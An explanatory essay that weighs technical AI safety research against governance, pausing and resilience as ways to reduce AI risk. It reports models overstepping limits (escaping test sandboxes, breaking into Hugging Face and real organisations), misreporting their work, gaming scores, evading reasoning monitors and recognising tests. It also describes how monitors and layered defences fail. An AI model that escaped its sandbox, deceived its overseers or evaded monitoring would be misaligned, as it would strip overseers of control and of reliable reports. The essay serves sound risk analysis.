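# Ways to Protect and Improve Human Lives as AI Advances, Compared with Technical Safety Research

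## What are the dangers, and which strategies address them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people do with their minds. The leading systems are general-purpose, so a single trained model can write software, answer questions in medicine or law and, once a developer connects it to tools, work through a long task alone as an "agent". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users at 700 million or more and describes benefits in healthcare, research and education. But some of the people who build these systems fear that later ones could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance of that above 10% within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).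 He added that "the risk from present models is low", as quoted in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

An existential danger is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could remove would qualify, even if it killed few people. "Near-term" means from the next few years to about two decades. Technical safety work is research and engineering on AI systems themselves, meant to make them behave as intended and to show whether they do. Governance consists of the laws, agreements, company rules and oversight that decide what AI developers build and how people use it. Societal resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, including harm from AI. These three approaches overlap. Members of the United States Congress are weighing whether to require continuous independent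 evaluation of the most advanced models, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That requirement would be governance, but the evaluators would be doing technical safety work.

These dangers are urgent because AI is progressing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a correction in March cut recent values by up to a fifth. By May, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it warned that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above that level.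 Times are much shorter under a stricter standard of success. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that agents could "reliably" finish some programming tasks of about half an hour. AI developers also report rapid progress, based on their own measurements. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May, and OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction.

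### Four routes to disaster

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It requires no malice, because developers train systems to reach goals, and a capable system may reach them by means that nobody wanted. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The larger fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind of intellectual work. People can direct those who know much more than they do, as patients and voters direct specialists. Martin therefore goes too far in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* in arguing that people who build models more capable than themselves have by definition lost the ability to impose their will on them. But patients and voters are helped by courts, rival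 specialists and the specialist's need for a livelihood, and nobody knows how much of this would carry over to software.

Researchers also disagree about how software could kill billions of people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a system that tricks a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, because temperature, sequence and order all matter and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can test the prediction. Xing's point is a strong reason to doubt that a system with today's abilities could succeed. The main question is whether it would also apply to a system that surpassed every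 living biologist, and there is no evidence to settle that.

In deliberate misuse, an AI follows the instructions of a user who wants to do harm. The evidence for this danger is more concrete. Martin cites an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The obstacles Xing describes would also hinder a human attacker, but a human can already do physical work and may have a laboratory.

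The two other routes are slower and need no attack. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Concentration of power becomes a danger when AI can replace those people, because a government, company or faction that controls the AI could then rule without consent. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw about a 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040.

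Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. It might happen without anyone being to blame. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors, cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), trace the danger to interactions among many social systems, each drifting away from human control. David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, described this to the Los Angeles Times as "handing over more and more power" while AI automates more of the economy and society.

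### How likely is a disaster?

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has polled AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it asked how likely AI progress was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who received this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Of 19,874 researchers invited, 2,052 replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses. It suspects that the sample underrepresents staff of the leading AI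 companies, because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

The wording of a question can change the answers a lot. In the same survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing. Since wording can shift a forecast by 56 years, the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate of extinction risk means little.

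The Forecasting Research Institute got much lower figures when it asked its panel a narrower question, about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put this chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without assuming either pace. These figures don't flatly contradict the AI Impacts survey, because the two questions cover different outcomes. A permanent loss of human power that killed no one would count only in the survey, while a plague that killed more than a tenth of humanity and then ended would count only in the institute's question. The survey question also sets no deadline.

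Individual estimates differ far more than medians do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Sources also report different numbers for the same person. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is at 10–20% in that list and at 50% in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The meaning of an estimate can also change when others repeat it. According to the Associated Press, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 1-in-4 chance that things go "really, really badly"; the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 25% chance of extinction.

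Discussion did not close the gap in an earlier study by the institute, which brought together 22 people who disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. Asking AI models does not help either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question, but the models learned from human writing, so their answers are not independent evidence.

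Some critics would discard these probability estimates altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated method produces them, and that a government should have a better reason than a guess for restricting people's freedom. The first claim is correct. The second is a good reason to distrust any policy that would be worthwhile if the risk were 10% but not if it were 2%. It is a weaker reason for doing nothing, because inaction also rests on a guess, namely that the risk is small.

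### A chain of four factors

A simple chain shows where the different strategies could help, even if nobody knows the true numbers. For loss of control and misuse:

risk = chance that someone builds a dangerous system × chance that it turns, or someone turns it, against people × chance that defences fail × chance that society does not recover

According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the researcher Joe Carlsmith had earlier multiplied a series of such factors and estimated a more than 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Reviewers who used his model with their own inputs got different results.

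Multiplying four made-up probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5) gives a total risk of 4%. Halving any one of them reduces the risk to 2%, and halving a second reduces it to 1%, so the second success removes fewer percentage points than the first. Equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects. Lowering the chance that the system turns against people from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the total risk to 2%, while lowering the chance that someone builds the system from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces it only to 3.5%. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't show which strategy is best. That depends on how much halving each probability would cost and whether anyone can achieve it.

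Estimating the factors in the chain separately is misleading because they are correlated. A careless world is likely to have badly tested systems, weak defences and poor emergency plans. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the chance of a dangerous system is 0.8 in both. The other factors are 0.35, 0.8 and 0.8 in the careless world, and 0.05, 0.2 and 0.2 in the careful one, so they average 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 4%. But the risk is about 17.9% in the careless world and 0.2% in the careful one, which averages to 9%. The multiplication is correct only if each factor is the chance of that step going wrong given that the earlier ones already have. For example, a system that can get past its developers is also the kind most likely to get past everyone else's defences.

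A strategy can also improve one factor while worsening another. If only the most careful developers slowed down, a dangerous system might arrive later but be built by less careful developers.

Concentration of power and gradual disempowerment do not fit the chain. The AI may obey its owners perfectly and never "turn". Defences against viruses and hackers have no attack to stop. Recovery would depend on people who have lost the means to bring it about.

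### Where each strategy acts

| Strategy | Where it acts | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing or pausing development | Whether and when someone builds a dangerous system; extra time may strengthen every later step | Survival |
| International limits | The same, across borders | Survival |
| Law and outside oversight | What developers build, and whether it turns against people | Survival and welfare |
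| Technical safety work | Whether the system turns against people or helps those who would misuse it | Survival, and more reliable products |
| Defences against biological and cyber attack | Whether defences fail | Survival, and protection from ordinary disease and crime |
| Emergency preparation | Whether defences fail and whether society recovers | Survival |
| Protection against concentrated power | The two slower routes | Survival of humanity's prospects, and freedom |
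| Wider sharing of the gains | Outside the chain; may slow gradual disempowerment | Welfare |

Technical safety work is strongest at the second step. It helps least when the AI does exactly what a powerful owner wants, and a laboratory result alone cannot make a careless competitor adopt it. Defences and emergency plans, by contrast, can work without the developer's cooperation, but they take effect only after something has gone wrong.

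Sharing the gains from AI belongs in the comparison because it would matter even without a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast implies a 90% chance that, even with rapid progress, AI will cause no catastrophe of the size the institute asked about by 2100. In most of those futures, how well people live would depend on who receives the income, medicines and free time that AI makes possible.

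## What does technical safety research achieve, and what is beyond its reach?

Technical safety work mainly affects one factor in the chain: the chance that a dangerous system acts against people or helps someone misuse it. Researchers call a system "aligned" when it behaves as people intend. Some methods produce this behaviour, and others test for it.

### How the methods work

Developers train a model to predict enormous amounts of text. This gives it knowledge but leaves its behaviour erratic, so they train it again on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model until the second model rates its answers highly. A common variant replaces many of the human judges with an AI that applies written principles. In *AI Alignment Strategies from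 a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that human feedback also makes a model more useful, which helps explain why companies adopted it so readily and why some critics say that safety research speeds up AI progress.

The score only approximates what people want. A judge who cannot tell whether an answer is true may reward one that merely sounds true. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which optimising harder against such a score improved the results at first and then made them worse.

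Researchers are therefore looking for ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. In "debate", two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. In "weak-to-strong" training, a more capable model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and sometimes outperforms the supervisor. Experiments support these methods on some tasks but not all. Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained using debate.

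Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. A researcher can show a model examples of honesty, record the activity of its artificial neurons and find the pattern that goes with them. Strengthening or weakening that pattern changes how the model behaves. The method takes little compute, and its evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes. But it can fail if no stable pattern corresponds to a dangerous tendency, and training a model against a pattern may make it better at deceiving instead of more honest.

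Testing covers both what a model can do and what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to find unknown security flaws but leave them alone when told to. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, describes how OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence about tendencies. Fixed tests let researchers compare generations of models, but they cover only known problems. Observing real use shows how a model behaves outside the laboratory. AI "auditors" that search for misbehaviour can find new problems but cannot show how often they occur in practice.

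After the tests, other AI systems or people continue to monitor what a model does as it works, and sometimes the reasoning it writes down, and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained internet access from a training environment that the company had intended to keep offline. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The system doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to give that order.

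A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see where the argument is weakest. OpenAI requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases, according to IT之家. But a safety case adds no new measurements, so if the tests it relies on misrepresent the model, its conclusion will be wrong too.

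### Automated safety research

AI can now do some technical safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to correct. The failures included deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

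The score measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. If a method raises a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70%, it has closed half the gap. The researchers combined three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every test to score above zero. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

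The agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures, according to Anthropic, where part of the team works. For every failure, the leading method also improved the result on a test that the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement did not carry over to others.

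The study's comparison with human researchers is less informative. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people submitted an idea once and never saw a score. The automated figure is also exaggerated because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed that. Anthropic's summary compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for people, but the 20% is an average of six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The difference in cost is clearer,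 at roughly $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

The team also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable, spent about 60 hours choosing the training data. Training on the best data set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Both percentages cover only the ten failures in the study, so they don't show that such a small data set could replace the rest of Anthropic's training.

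A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The larger limitation is that the agents need a test to improve against. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, and that others may appear only during days of independent work. They worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Much of the fear about loss of control concerns such failures in systems more capable than any tested so far.

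### Better scores, but harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But Astra's "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, was harder to monitor than Sol's. It was less likely to contain incriminating information, and when OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded.

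OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitors, and it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. Even so, being less able to read the model's reasoning makes the good alignment results less convincing, because reading it is one way to check whether good behaviour in a test is genuine. Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be behaving well because it recognised the tests. However, recognising a test does not always make a model look better than it is. In other OpenAI research that РБК-Україна describes, models that paid more attention to how they were being judged obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

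Evidence from outside the company is less favourable. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulations in which models could carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. Mint reported that Astra was more likely than Sol to do so without authorisation. The institute stressed that the tests involved no attacks on real systems. The result suggests that a model can do worse on outside tests even as it improves on its developer's own.

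Tests did stop the release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes continued a project without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Mint, it was also less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

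This was a success for testing, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over tendencies it had measured before any customer encountered them. But OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more awareness of being tested and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, so its standard evidently allows some of it.

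Holding back a release also doesn't prevent harm from a model's use inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have been involved. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the same general point to Axios in November, when staff of both companies said that some unreleased models had become harder to control. That month, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began checking alignment and monitoring from within OpenAI, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

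### Do the methods fail together?

No single method is reliable, so developers combine several, an approach called "defence in depth". Dung and Mai illustrate its appeal with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is still 10%.

Reality is probably in between, and even a modest shared weakness makes it much more likely that all the methods fail together. Suppose that three methods each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose half of each method's failures have a single common cause, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. This cause is present 5% of the time and always makes all three methods fail. The chance of a joint failure is then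 just over 5%, about 50 times as high. Adding seven more methods with the same weakness would leave it at about 5%, while adding one method that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would cut it to about 1.5%.

Dung and Mai's October 2025 analysis compares seven training and interpretability methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. These include a sudden jump in AI abilities, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, and tasks on which judging an answer is no easier than producing one. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses, because all three adjust the same kind of model using judgements of its output. Debate and interpretability have largely different weaknesses, so combining them would cover nearly every condition on the list, provided that debate works in practice. Six of the seven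 methods are vulnerable to a model learning to behave well in situations like those in its training and differently elsewhere.

Dung and Mai's analysis rests on their judgement, not on experiments. It records only whether a condition could defeat a method, not how likely that is, so readers can't use it to calculate the chance of several methods failing together. Dung and Mai deliberately left out testing and monitoring, which might fail for different reasons. The Astra results give some reason to doubt that they would, since a model that hid its aims from its trainers could also mislead its testers and anyone reading its reasoning. Monitoring actions should depend less on the model's honesty, and thezvi reports that monitors with access to both actions and reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

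### What better techniques cannot settle

A technique protects people only if developers use it. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for the money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would be perfectly safe, but the tax would be so high that hardly anyone would do it. Serious proposals have the same problem. "Scientist AI", a design for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, avoids most of the weaknesses that the common methods share, but for the foreseeable future it would probably be less capable than its rivals. Competition therefore favours methods with a low safety tax, which tend to fail together. Research can lower the tax, but it cannot make a careless company accept whatever tax remains.

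Open-weight models raise a different problem, because anyone who has the parameters can train the model further. Dev and colleagues (2026), whom Großmann cites, found that removing a model's safety training was easier than increasing its biological abilities. The developer also can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. This suggests that a developer could do more by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. But useful and harmful knowledge overlap, and other work that Großmann cites found a trade-off between removing harmful abilities and keeping a model useful.

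Harm can also come from many systems that each behave acceptably. An AI system can write hundreds of applications or public comments with little effort. Each may be legitimate, but together they can overwhelm an office that relied on the effort of writing them to limit how many it received. Groups of agents can also behave worse than single agents. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Großmann acknowledges that none of the group experiments he reviews established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so better training might correct some of those results. It would not keep offices from being overwhelmed by applications, because each system writing them does what its user asked.

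### Is alignment "neither solvable nor sufficient"?

Großmann argues in a November 2026 paper that alignment has no clear target, that nobody can guarantee it, and that achieving it would not make society safe.

Großmann points out that people disagree about values, that values change, and that AI may change them. This is a serious problem when choosing the target for a system that advises on politics or allocates public money. It matters much less for preventing extinction, since people who disagree about nearly everything else don't want AI to kill them. Großmann answers that nobody can identify every catastrophe in advance, because small changes in a complex society can have large effects. He is right about slow damage to institutions, but people don't need a theory of human values to recognise that AI agents shouldn't break into another company's computers.

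Großmann's case against guarantees draws on mathematical results. No general procedure can determine, for every program of a sufficiently expressive kind, whether it has a given property such as safety. The same is true of ordinary software, yet engineers build dependable programs by restricting the design and testing the result. Großmann grants that these are worst-case results and that success is possible in restricted settings. The results rule out a method that could certify the safety of every system, but researchers can still do a lot to make failures rarer.

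His argument from scale is harder to answer. If each of the 700 million people who use AI every week makes one request, and one request in a million goes badly wrong, there are 700 failures a week. A tenfold improvement would reduce this to 70. That is well worthwhile if the failures are separate and people can repair the damage, but 70 would still be far too many if a single failure could spread or do permanent harm.

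Großmann is also right that alignment is insufficient. The flood of applications shows this, and an obedient AI in the hands of a tyrant is an even clearer example. But alignment may still be necessary, because regulators and emergency planners will find their work far harder if AI systems misreport what they have done or carry on after an order to stop. Großmann largely accepts this. He calls alignment "an important form of risk control" that should complement political and social measures, which is a milder conclusion than his title suggests.

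Alignment is necessary in this sense only if someone builds systems powerful enough to be dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Großmann quotes, wants to halt AI development until researchers solve the alignment problem. If he is right that they can never solve it once and for all, the halt would never end.

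## Would slowing or pausing AI development make people safer?

Some people inside the AI companies also support slowing AI development, though the halt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants is the most far-reaching version of the idea. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work on their strongest models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down.

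### What a delay is supposed to buy

Delaying a dangerous AI system from 2028 to 2030 reduces the danger only if people use the extra time well. Researchers might learn to understand existing models and correct their failures. Testers might examine a new model for months before it does important work. Legislators might require careful development, and the people who run computer networks and public health services might repair weaknesses before someone uses AI to exploit them.

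In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He suggests they would have plenty to study, calling today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

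The value of a delay depends heavily on whether he is right about that. If the worst failures already appear in a weaker form in today's models, each month of study reduces the danger. If they appear only in far more capable systems, as Chen and colleagues fear some will, researchers may run out of useful things to do. A pause that kept the best models away from safety researchers would also slow their work, because AI now does some of it.

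Suppose that building an AI system today carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that each year of preparation cuts the chance by a quarter. If every developer waits and prepares, the chance falls to 7.5% after one year and 5.6% after two. If they wait but nobody prepares, it stays at 10%, and people go without whatever cures the system might have brought in the meantime.

### Who would stop, and for how long?

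A company can pause on its own within a day, but its competitors can carry on. An industry-wide slowdown reduces that disadvantage, but it requires either a government order or cooperation between companies, which competition law may forbid. A national moratorium is legally binding, but only within that country. With a permanent ban, nobody has to judge when the danger has passed, but governments have to enforce it indefinitely.

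Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a worldwide ban. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any developer who built superintelligence with methods like today's would lose control of it, so it wouldn't help if a careful developer built it first. They would outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI techniques and put computing power under international monitoring. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced 2024 AI chips without that monitoring.

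In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes safe development is possible. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it.

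Amodei's September plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse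 AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump rejected the idea, telling the United Nations General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models. In November he proposed that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model in research on its successors, and let a qualified agency extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Safety research is exempt from the wait.

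The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström considers this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and writes that Amodei would slow down from 90 to 85 km/h even though the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. But the real delay would be shorter, because the previous model could continue the research while the new one waited.

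Slowing AI development makes people safer only if developers can recognize danger in time to stop. Amodei expects tests and evaluators to provide that warning, while Häggström thinks nobody knows at what point development becomes dangerous. A fixed pause doesn't solve this problem, because it ends on a set date regardless of test results. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's second essay. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes their view that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This requirement could stop development for as long as necessary, but someone would have to decide which safeguards are sufficient.

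### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The main proposal in Congress combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that merely "match" people across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also ban AI with "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans,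 or to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, this might cover existing models. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its own work, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was deception.

The pause would apply to systems whose training used at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the pause would cover systems well below today's frontier. While it lasted, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Unless the law made an exception, they also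 could not retrain a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set its rules. This would give legislators time to replace voluntary promises with law, but the pause could end without any progress in alignment. A president could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty.

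Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and approval before releasing each system. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperable. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

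Some AI company staff support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But neither version has become law, and both were still in committee after the Democrats won control of both chambers in November, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. On 2 December Sanders was still asking the Senate for a pause. The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. If Congress passed them, Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. His Executive Order 14409 already rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

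### What happened when companies paused in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work after security failures. After it traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

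The new controls did not prevent another escape less than a month later, when a research model got onto the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards, and it has since built its 35-second stop system. It must have lifted at least part of the pause within eight weeks, before it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

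On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

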